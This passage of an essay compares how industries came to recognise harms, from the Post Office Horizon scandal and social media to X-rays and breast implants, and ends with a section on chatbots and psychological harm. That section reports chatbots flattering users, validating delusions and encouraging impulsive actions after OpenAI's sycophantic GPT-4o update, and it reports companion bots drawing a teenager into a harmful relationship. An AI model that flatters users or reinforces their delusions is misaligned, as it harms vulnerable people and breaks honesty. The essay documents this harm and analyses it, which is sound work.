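Legislators responded more quickly when a child was hurt. Zackery Lystedt was 13 when he suffered a severe brain injury in a school game in 2006. In 2009 Washington State passed a law in his name that required schools to keep injured players off the field until a health professional had cleared them, and by early 2014 all the other states had similar laws. The NFL campaigned for these laws, which protected young players at almost no cost to the league and did not apply to its own games.

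### The Post Office's Horizon software

The state-owned British Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in 1999. Fujitsu ran the software, and faults in it made money appear to be missing from branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up the apparent shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Many later recalled that the Post Office helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, which made it harder for them to see that someone else was at fault.

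Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, complained about Horizon from 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. In a separate dispute over a branch in Lancashire, an expert appointed by both sides concluded that the Horizon installation there was defective. The Post Office settled that case confidentially in 2004 and continued to prosecute other subpostmasters based on Horizon data.

*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. Bates and others founded an association later that year, but prosecutions continued for years. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness, but the people his evidence had helped convict did not learn of the warning until 2020.

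The association made it possible for 555 subpostmasters to bring a joint case with money from a commercial litigation funder. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, of which about £12 million was left after legal and funding costs. A few days later the judge ruled that Horizon had contained serious faults that could create false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in one day. But each convicted person had to appeal separately, and by the end of 2023 the courts had cleared fewer than 100 out of more than 900.

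ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* from 1 to 4 January 2024. Six days after the last episode, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to overturn the convictions all at once. On 16 January Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, apologised to a committee of MPs and said the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. Parliament passed the law in May.

The drama contained hardly any evidence that the judge had not already accepted. But it gave millions of people a reason to care about a judgment that few had read, and the government had to call an election within about a year. It also showed people convicted of theft as honest shopkeepers, which many of their neighbours had not believed they were. Ministers had a proposal ready to adopt, since in December 2023 an official advisory board had recommended clearing everyone. When the film about Alice Jefferson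 appeared in 1982, the British government likewise had recommendations available that it had earlier shelved. A public inquiry was due to question the Post Office's former executives later in 2024, so ministers might have acted that year anyway, but probably not in January.

The drama had less effect on the stages that cost the most money. The journalist John Hyde argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) that compensation has remained slow and adversarial, and he blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. The Post Office says it is committed to paying people fairly and quickly. In June 2026, more than two years after the apology, a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Some of the accused did not even benefit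 from the new attention. The government's welfare department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help, and *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, July 2026) reported that the department's review of those cases had stalled.

### Social media and young users

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about depression and self-harm online. In January 2019 her father told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped to kill her. About two weeks later, before any court had considered the case, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". At the inquest an executive of Meta, Instagram's owner, apologised that some posts had broken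 its rules, but maintained that much of the rest was safe for teenagers to see. Molly's father campaigned for binding rules, and Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

The decisive disclosure in the United States came from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied thousands of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021 and gave them to regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that surveys of this kind could not establish a cause. It paused its plan for a version of Instagram for younger children within two weeks of the first article about teenagers.

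Haugen's documents gave state governments another claim to bring against Meta, that it had misled the public about what it knew, although they did not make it easier to trace any one teenager's depression to Instagram. A state can win such a case without proving what made each child ill, which avoids much of the difficulty that a high background rate creates. The states' investigation followed the newspaper reports, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), and dozens of states sued in 2023. The first trials came in 2026.

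| Case | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury imposes $375 million in March, and judge adds $567 million in August |
| First Los Angeles plaintiff, Kaley | Jury awards $6 million against Meta and Google in March, and both appeal in July |
| First federal school-district case | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settle in May, before trial |
| Second Los Angeles plaintiff | Settles with Google, TikTok and Snap, then drops claim against Meta without payment |
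| 47 states and several territories against Meta | Meta agrees in August to pay up to about $17 billion |

Kaley, a woman of 20, had used the platforms compulsively since early childhood. The jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). One juror said afterwards, "We wanted them to feel it." Meta earns $6 million in about a quarter of an hour, so the award itself was trivial. It mattered because thousands of similar lawsuits were waiting (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026), and a thousand such awards would come to $6 billion.

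An appeals court may still overturn the award. The trial judge refused to, but Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported Google's appeal a few days later. The plaintiffs' cases also vary in strength. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*, lawyers warned against predicting the outcomes of thousands of cases from the first two.

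Meta's settlement with the states illustrates several parts of the comparison. The company had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible. Even a 1.2% chance of paying that amount would be an expected cost of about $17 billion. By settling in the second week of the trial, Meta also kept its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, off the witness stand. It will pay over ten years, at a yearly cost of less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

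The remedy may well cost Meta more than the payments, because its income depends on how long people stay. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes an agreement that gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six in the morning, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block lengthens. Meta also withholds about 30% of the money unless YouTube and TikTok adopt such measures and together pay a comparable sum. The limits cost Meta less if teenagers cannot avoid them by moving to a competitor. A company forced to accept a remedy therefore gains from seeing it imposed on the whole industry, and the states have a reason to pursue the other platforms because about $5 billion depends on it.

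Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. He also reports the objection that some of the product changes would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. The settlement thus brought two stages of recognition, compensation and a change to the product, without public acknowledgement. It also does not bind other companies. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, credits the settlement to years of pressure from families, advocates and state attorneys general. The states' money goes largely to public programmes, and EPIC notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. While they remain open, Meta has a strong financial reason not to concede that its products make children ill.

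### Secret settlements

Companies have often paid settlements over a harm for years without acknowledging it. In 1933 the American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville settled eleven workers' claims for about $30,000, on condition that their lawyer would bring no more. It kept selling asbestos for another half-century. DuPont settled with Bilott's first clients, a family of cattle farmers, for an undisclosed sum in 2001. TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial, also on undisclosed terms.

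The cost view can explain these silences, even though the companies were plainly paying for denial, because a secret settlement is usually a cheap way to keep denying the harm. It closes the case most likely to succeed, prevents that victim's documents from helping others, and leaves the chance of being held responsible (p) almost unchanged. The victim has little reason to refuse, because a warning would benefit strangers.

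Some scholars defend confidential settlements, arguing that a shrewd victim can charge for silence. If secrecy is worth $50 million to a company, the victim can demand nearly that much, and the company pays for the full harm without a long trial. Shapira and Zingales reply that victims seldom know how many other people a product has injured, so they cannot tell what their silence is worth. Files from one case can also expose other companies. Bilott's led to lawsuits against other makers and users of similar chemicals. Shapira and Zingales propose a tax on confidential settlements, with exemptions to protect privacy.

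Secret settlements expose a weakness in the view. If we assume silence was cheap whenever a company stayed silent and expensive whenever it confessed, no history could contradict the view. A fair test would estimate the costs before the company decides, as the insurers did when they refused to cover asbestos workers, but Shapira and Zingales worked from sums that DuPont paid decades after its decision. The order of events is easier to check, and it fits the view reasonably well. The NFL and Meta both paid before admitting anything. Fujitsu apologised first, but the apology had cost it little.

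The Post Office fits this view less well. It denied the faults in Horizon for so long that compensation had passed £1 billion by 2025, many times the cost of investigating the early complaints. Its managers may have sincerely trusted the software, or they may have expected never to lose. They also had little of their own money at stake, because taxpayers have paid most of the bill. Similarly, when the news about PFOA came out, the DuPont executives of 1984 had died or retired, or were not named in the press. Managers who admit a harm face embarrassment and lost profits at once, while the consequences of denying it fall on their successors. So an organisation can keep denying a harm long after admitting it would be cheaper.

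Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties can give a company more reason to hide what it knows, or to avoid finding out. Leaks may have the same effect. In 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted or suppressed studies of children's safety in virtual reality, and one said the control had tightened after Haugen's disclosures. Meta denied suppressing research. A whistleblower may therefore speed up recognition of one harm but reduce the evidence available about later ones.

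If the cost view is right, companies facing lawsuits over AI psychological harm will add safeguards and settle individual claims well before they admit that a chatbot injured anyone. The injuries are recent, so the penalties will not be discounted over many years, as DuPont's were. Lawyers can also demand the chatbot conversations, which gives companies a good reason to settle before a jury reads them.

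## How much the standing of victims explains

The claim that an industry listens only when the right person gets hurt could mean three different things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others. Anyone making the claim also has to specify which stage of recognition they mean.

- Necessity. No industry reaches the stage until the harm has reached someone with standing. A single industry that got there earlier would refute this.
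- Sufficiency. Once the harm reaches someone with standing, the stage follows within a few years. A single very long delay would refute this.
- Acceleration. When the evidence, the cost and the organised pressure are similar, industries reach the stage sooner on average if the victims have more standing. No single case can refute this. It would take a comparison of many harms in which victims with high and low standing waited equally long.

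The claim that sympathetic victims are necessary is the easiest to reject. American officials limited vinyl chloride after it had killed a few tank cleaners, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 although its batteries had killed nobody. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, are an even clearer case. The European Environment Agency dates the first warning about them to 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, when no one could have named a single person whose skin cancer came from ozone loss. It doesn't help to argue that the tank cleaners became sympathetic once newspapers had described their deaths, because no case could refute the claim if any victim counts as sympathetic after the event.

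### Why the famous cases mislead

Histories of recognised harms are enough to test whether recognition requires victims with standing, but not whether such victims are sufficient for recognition or speed it up. The table uses invented numbers to show why. Suppose that 200 products injure people and that the victims' standing has no effect on whether or when the harm is recognised. Most have many users, so 160 of the products injure at least one person who is prominent or easy to sympathise with.

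| | Binding rule within 20 years | No rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one victim with standing | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| No such victim | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the table, the chance of a rule is 50% whether or not a victim has standing. A historian who studies only the 100 products that got a rule will find a victim with standing in 80 of them, and may well conclude that such victims bring about rules. To see the mistake, the historian would also have to study the products without a rule, but few people write histories of harms that nobody recognised.

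Recognition also makes victims famous. Few people would know Nellie Kershaw's name today if her inquest had not led to the asbestos regulations. If journalists later find a sympathetic victim for ten of the 20 products in the bottom left cell, the historian's figure rises from 80% to 90%, even though the victims' standing has no effect on recognition. A researcher can avoid this bias only by recording how people saw the victims before the industry or the government acted.

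### The X-ray pioneers

The history of X-rays suggests that victims' standing is not enough to bring about safety rules very early. Most of the early victims who left a record were doctors, scientists or their assistants, and they could publish accounts of their own injuries. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla were among those who noted injuries to eyes and skin the following year, according to Lambert's chapter *Radiation* in the first *Late lessons* volume. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904.

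Some of their colleagues still blamed static electricity or the unusual sensitivity of the injured person. To test this, the physicist Elihu Thomson held his left little finger in the beam over several days, and damaged it severely. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use as little exposure as possible. He also proposed that shielding be considered adequate if a photographic plate outside the tube did not fog within seven minutes. Los Alamos Science's *Radiation and Risk* (1995) dates the first proposed dose limit to 1902. The German Radiological Society published voluntary protection rules in 1913. Britain had no legal regulations on radiation safety until 1961, 65 years after the first reports of injury, and did not regulate medical radiation separately until 1988.

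The victims' standing was therefore not enough to produce a binding rule. Acknowledgement came much sooner. Doctors were describing burns in print within a year, and some changed their practice soon afterwards.

Other things also delayed the rules. X-rays were extremely useful, and until 1928 there was no agreed unit for setting a limit. Burns appeared quickly, but cancers took years. By 1934 researchers had counted more than 200 radiologists who had apparently died of these cancers. The victims also belonged to the profession that would have had to accept the rules. In 1899 the New York journalist John Dennis called for states to license X-ray operators, but no one acted on the idea for decades. Doctors' standing may even have delayed regulation, because the public trusted them to protect themselves and their patients. In the 1940s and 1950s nearly every shoe shop had an X-ray machine for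 looking at children's feet, and no law restricted it.

The death of William Ironside Bruce, a radiologist at Charing Cross Hospital in London, does seem to have made a difference. He died in March 1921, in his mid-forties, and his death was "a great shock to all", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* (2021). Newspapers questioned whether X-ray tubes had enough shielding, and the Roentgen Society, a scientific body, responded by disparaging the newspapers' grasp of science. Britain still got an X-ray and radium protection committee that year, and an international one followed in 1928. The timing suggests that Bruce's death hastened voluntary recommendations on protection, though it did not lead to a law for another forty years.

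### Silicone breast implants

Silicone breast implants were restricted, and women were compensated, before there was good evidence of the harm that most of them alleged. Surgeons first used the implants in 1962, 14 years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over medical devices. In 1984 a jury found that implants made by Dow Corning had given Maria Stern an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. The subject reached a wide public in December 1990 through a television programme presented by Connie Chung and a congressional hearing, according to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*.

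In April 1991 the FDA ordered manufacturers to submit evidence that the implants were safe and effective. That November its advisers found the companies' data inadequate but voted unanimously to keep the implants available while the companies collected more, according to the FDA's *Timeline of Breast Implant Activities* (2004). In January 1992 the agency called for a voluntary halt. The advisers concluded in February that nobody had established that the implants caused autoimmune disease. In April the FDA limited the implants to clinical studies, mainly of women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery, and refused to allow them for enlargement.

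Lawsuits against Dow Corning grew from 137 at the end of 1991 to 19,092 three years later. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in May 1995 and remained in it for nine years (European Rubber Journal, *Dow Corning emerges from Chapter 11*, 2004). More than 170,000 women had filed claims by the time it submitted a plan to pay $3.2 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Dow Corning Agrees to Pay $3.2 Billion in Breast Implant Case*). The company paid without admitting liability and maintained that implants did not cause disease (IndustryWeek, *Dow Corning Emerges From Almost Decade-Long Bankruptcy*, 2004).

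The science mostly supported the company. Large studies in 1994 and 1995 found no increase in connective tissue disease, the group of illnesses at issue. Congress then asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to review all the research. The resulting report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), pointed out that at least 1.5 million American women had implants, so some of them would have developed such diseases anyway. It found that these diseases, cancers and neurological illness were no more common in women with implants than in other women. But it found that ruptures, infections, painful hardening of the surrounding tissue and repeat operations were frequent enough to be the main safety problem. Many women therefore had good reason to complain, though about a different injury from the one the lawsuits centred on.

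Whether sympathy was responsible is less clear. About 70% of the implants were for enlargement, and many people would have had limited sympathy for a woman who chose cosmetic surgery. The FDA had a legal reason to act because the manufacturers had not supplied the required proof. Jurors had seen internal Dow Corning documents, and lawyers had a strong incentive to find more clients. Sympathy for cancer patients worked in the opposite direction, helping to keep the implants available to them.

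In 2006 the FDA allowed silicone breast implants back on the general market. In 2011 it identified a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that grows around the implant. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* counts 1,380 reported cases worldwide by June 2024, including 64 deaths. Textured implants account for 73% of the reports and smooth ones for 3%, while the rest do not specify the surface. The agency warns that such reports cannot establish how common the disease is. In July 2019 the manufacturer Allergan recalled its Biocell textured implants at the FDA's request.

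Women with implants presumably had much the same standing in 2011 as in 1990, but the FDA responded at very different speeds. It called for a halt 13 months after the 1990 television programme about autoimmune disease, although the evidence for that harm was weak. The recall over lymphoma came eight years after the agency identified the disease in 2011. Publicity and lawsuits explain the difference better than standing does. The small absolute risk of lymphoma may also have contributed, as may the law, which in 1991 put the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

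Whether silicone breast implants are linked to autoimmune disease is still not fully settled. *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies* (2019) analysed data on 99,993 patients. Women with silicone implants had about eight times the general population's rate of Sjögren's syndrome, seven times its rate of scleroderma and six times its rate of rheumatoid arthritis, according to Healio Rheumatology (2018). The FDA criticised the study, as *Silicone Breast Implants Linked to Number of Complications* reports. Women under long-term observation may also be more likely to be diagnosed than women in general. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024), in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*, still call the link contentious, although they report that removing the implants shows promise in relieving symptoms.

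### How many alarms were false

If sympathetic victims often led governments to regulate harmless products, there should be many cases like the 1992 restrictions. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second *Late lessons* volume. They checked 88 alleged false alarms, most of them put forward by critics of regulation, against the available scientific reviews and confirmed only four.

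| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists still disagreed or knew too little | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the product | 11 |
| The critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| Regulation would reduce one risk but raise another | 6 |
| Governments had acted needlessly | 4 |

So about a third of the alleged false alarms concerned real dangers, among them acid rain and lung cancer from other people's smoke. The figure of four depends on a strict definition. A case counted only if a government had acted and later research gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine in response. Breast implants are among the 32 disputed cases, despite the Institute of Medicine's conclusion. Hansen and Tickner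 acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

Their count is therefore good evidence that needless regulation is rarer than its critics believed. Victims' standing also had little to do with the four needless actions. Experiments on rats led to warning labels on saccharin, and animal studies held back the irradiation of food. The US government expected a maize disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among twelve soldiers, one of whom died, but the outbreak alarmed officials because it fitted several theories about when epidemics return.

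### The cases side by side

The next table groups the historical cases by stage. The ratings describe conditions before that stage. They are rough judgements, made with knowledge of how each case ended.

| Case | First warning | Standing | Clarity | Cost of acting | Organised pressure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rule or order** | | | | | | |
| X-rays, Britain | 1896 | High | High for burns, low for cancer | Low | Weak | 65 years |
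| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | Low | Low until 1924 | Medium | Weak | 33 years |
| Radithor, US | 1924 | High, but late | High | Low | Weak | 7 years |
| Smoking, US smokers | 1950 | Low | High | High | Weak | 16 years |
| Vinyl chloride cancer, US | 1970 | Low | High from 1974 | Medium | Strong | 4 years |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | No known victims | Medium | Medium | Medium | 13 years |
| Smoking, US bystanders | 1981 | High | Medium | Low | Strong | 7 years |
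| Implants and autoimmune disease, US | 1982 | Mixed | Low | Medium | Strong | 10 years |
| 737 MAX, US | 2018 | Mixed | High after second crash | High | Weak | 4½ months |
| Social media, Britain | 2019 | High | Low | High | Strong | 4 years |
| **Change to the product** | | | | | | |
| Thalidomide, nerve damage | 1959 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak | 19 months |
| Thalidomide, birth defects | 1961 | High | High | Medium | Weak | 11 days |
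| Implants and lymphoma | 2011 | Mixed | High | Medium | Medium | 8 years |
| **Compensation** | | | | | | |
| Radium dial painters | 1924 | Low, then high | High | Low | Medium | 4 years |
| PFOA, first large payments | 1984 | Low | Low | Low | Weak at first | 21 years |
| Horizon, joint settlement | 2000 | Low | Medium | Medium | Strong from 2009 | 19 years |
| **Public acknowledgement** | | | | | | |
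| Football and CTE | 2005 | High | Medium | High | Strong | 11 years |

Binding rules took 65, 7, 7 and 4 years where victims had high standing, and 33, 16 and 4 years where they had low standing. Leaving out X-rays, the 65-year case, would make high standing appear to speed up rules. But Radithor should also be left out, because the government's case began before Eben Byers fell ill, and that would leave only two high-standing cases to compare with three low-standing ones.

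The date of the warning separates the quick cases from the slow ones about as well as the standing of the victims does. Warnings before 1970 led to a rule after 7 to 65 years, and those since 1970 after 13 years at most. Governments had more agencies able to act by then. But part of the difference is an artefact, because a warning from 2019 has had at most seven years to lead to a rule, and the table leaves out recent harms that still have no rule.

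Rating each of the four influences as just high or low gives 16 possible combinations, but there are only 17 rows, and several of them concern the same product. Strong organisation also often accompanies high standing, so no calculation on these cases could show how much of the lag is due to each.

The cases can still show that victims' standing is not necessary for recognition, nor sufficient for a binding rule. Judging by their dates, standing probably brings recognition forward most when the evidence and the remedy are ready and only the will to act is missing. Ironside Bruce's death, the asbestos film of 1982 and the Horizon drama of 2024 all came after experts had worked out what to do. When Bruce died, for example, radiologists had known how to shield an X-ray tube for twenty years. However, all three examples are British, and the pattern comes from the cases themselves, so it needs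 testing on others.

### A study that starts from first warnings

A better study would start from warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could draw a random sample of warnings from records with known dates, such as case reports in medical journals or the annual reports of factory inspectors. The sample would include warnings that had no effect and warnings that were wrong.

One team would then rate the victims' standing, the clarity of the evidence, the cost of acting and the strength of organised groups. Its members would see only documents from before a fixed date, perhaps one year after the warning, with the product's name removed. Two people would rate each case separately to check whether they agreed. A second team, without access to the ratings, would record when, if ever, each industry reached each of the five stages.

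Statisticians have a standard way to analyse such data, which doctors use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that an industry still short of a given stage will reach it in the next year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁S + b₂E + b₃C + b₄P)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance t years after the warning, and S, E, C and P are the ratings for standing, evidence, cost and pressure. If S is 1 for high standing and 0 for low, exp(b₁) is the factor by which high standing multiplies the yearly chance of recognition when the other ratings are equal. A value of 2 would mean high standing doubles the chance, and a value close to 1 would be evidence against the idea that it speeds recognition. The calculation also includes harms that are still unrecognised, using the number of years since the warning. The ratings could also change over time, for instance when a prominent person falls ill.

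The study would have to be large. If half the warnings involved victims with high standing, and standing were unrelated to the other ratings, researchers would need about 65 recognised harms for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of recognition. If one warning in five led to recognition, they would need about 325 warnings. In practice they would need more, because standing and organised pressure tend to occur together.

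Raters who know the history of thalidomide would recognise the case even with the name removed, so raters would have to report which cases they recognised, and the analysis could be repeated without those. A harder problem is that doctors and inspectors had already decided whose illnesses to record. People whom nobody believed would be missing from the sample, so the study would probably underestimate how much standing matters.

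## How AI companies came to acknowledge psychological harm, 2023 to 2026

Historians of asbestos had to work out from archives who knew what and when. Much of that kind of information about chatbots is already public, because AI companies date their announcements and some of their employees have talked to journalists. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters.

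### The first warnings

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to them. He thought that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, creates a conflict that could feed a delusion, especially if the chatbot agrees with far-fetched ideas (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT psychosis?*). He had no cases to report and instead made up examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes his concern as a gut feeling he had after trying the products. Because his editorial was a hypothesis, it was a weaker warning than Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos, which concerned injuries that had already happened.

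OpenAI's own staff had discussed a related danger three years earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this episode, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an AI companion app, and some users wrote online that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

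In 2024 OpenAI also reported that people who used a more humanlike version of its chatbot seemed to form emotional connections with it. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI warned in the report that such relationships could reduce users' need for human contact. These documents show that OpenAI foresaw a risk, but not that it knew at the time of anyone ChatGPT had injured.

### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

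The first widely reported death came before Østergaard's editorial. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations about climate change with a character on the app Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. In response, Chai's makers added a message that directed users in distress to sources of help.

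Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, along with Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. On the day she sued, Character.AI announced new safeguards, including stricter filters for minors and a notice to anyone who had been chatting for an hour.

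Other families brought similar claims, one of them over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing press reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

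Setzer was a sympathetic victim with no standing in the industry, and Character.AI changed its product the day his mother sued. But he had died nearly eight months earlier, so the lawsuit and publicity probably mattered more than his death. His case also had little visible effect on OpenAI, which did not introduce reminders for people in long sessions until August 2025, ten months after Character.AI announced a similar notice.

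### The sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. Before a release, the company tests a few candidate versions on some of its users and compares their responses. Users liked one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had told colleagues that it seemed off because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking.

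Users immediately complained about the sycophancy of OpenAI's updated GPT‑4o, its tendency to agree with and flatter them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the chatbot had supported outright delusions and that AI experts and former executives were among those who voiced concern. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could "cause distress".

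OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. One likely cause was a training change that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before the release, though its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

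The withdrawal only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The cost view would explain both decisions. The company lost little by removing an update that embarrassed it, but going back further would have meant giving up improvements that customers wanted.

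### Delusions in ordinary users

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders started getting emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some senior staff to look into the emails. That month a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had a "delusional breakdown" while using ChatGPT, as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such cases were.

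With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the company had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the product daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is weak evidence of harm, since distress can also lead to heavy use. Researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

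Those reports began in early May. *Rolling Stone* described a teacher whose partner had come to trust ChatGPT over her within four or five weeks. He wept as he read its messages aloud (passage reproduced in FlowingData, *When AI chatbots affect real relationships*, 2025). People on Reddit had been sharing similar stories about relatives (Tangermann, *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*). In June the *New York Times* reported on a Manhattan accountant with no relevant psychiatric history who had become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said in that article that a person slowly going insane looks to a company like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

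OpenAI told the newspaper that it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). By calling the behavior "existing", OpenAI placed the origin of the problem in the user. But that month Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, some employees told him about their own relatives' and friends' difficulties and offered to help. This is a rare record of people inside a company knowing victims personally, although Heidecke's team had already begun its work.

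Public interest was growing too. Monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. He had also been hearing from users and their relatives. A journal received his follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, on 24 July (Østergaard, 2025).

### Geoff Lewis's posts

On 15 July 2025 Geoff Lewis, managing partner of Bedrock, a firm that had invested heavily in OpenAI, posted a video on X about a hidden "non-governmental system". He said it had targeted him, harmed more than 7,000 people and caused twelve deaths. He also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's answers and wrote that the chatbot had independently recognised the system. Readers noticed that the answers resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, an online collection of horror fiction written as secret files. The model had presumably learned from these stories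 and imitated them when Lewis used similar language.

Many of Lewis's peers concluded from his posts that he was having a mental health crisis connected with ChatGPT. No published diagnosis supports this, and Lewis rejected it. The Daily Dot's *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly* reproduces posts in which he wrote that the video "wasn't a collapse" and that the system was real. The investor Jason Calacanis said on his podcast that he could not tell whether it was performance art. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, was more certain, calling it the first time that "AI-induced psychosis" had affected "a well-respected and high achieving individual", as Wilkins reports in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*.

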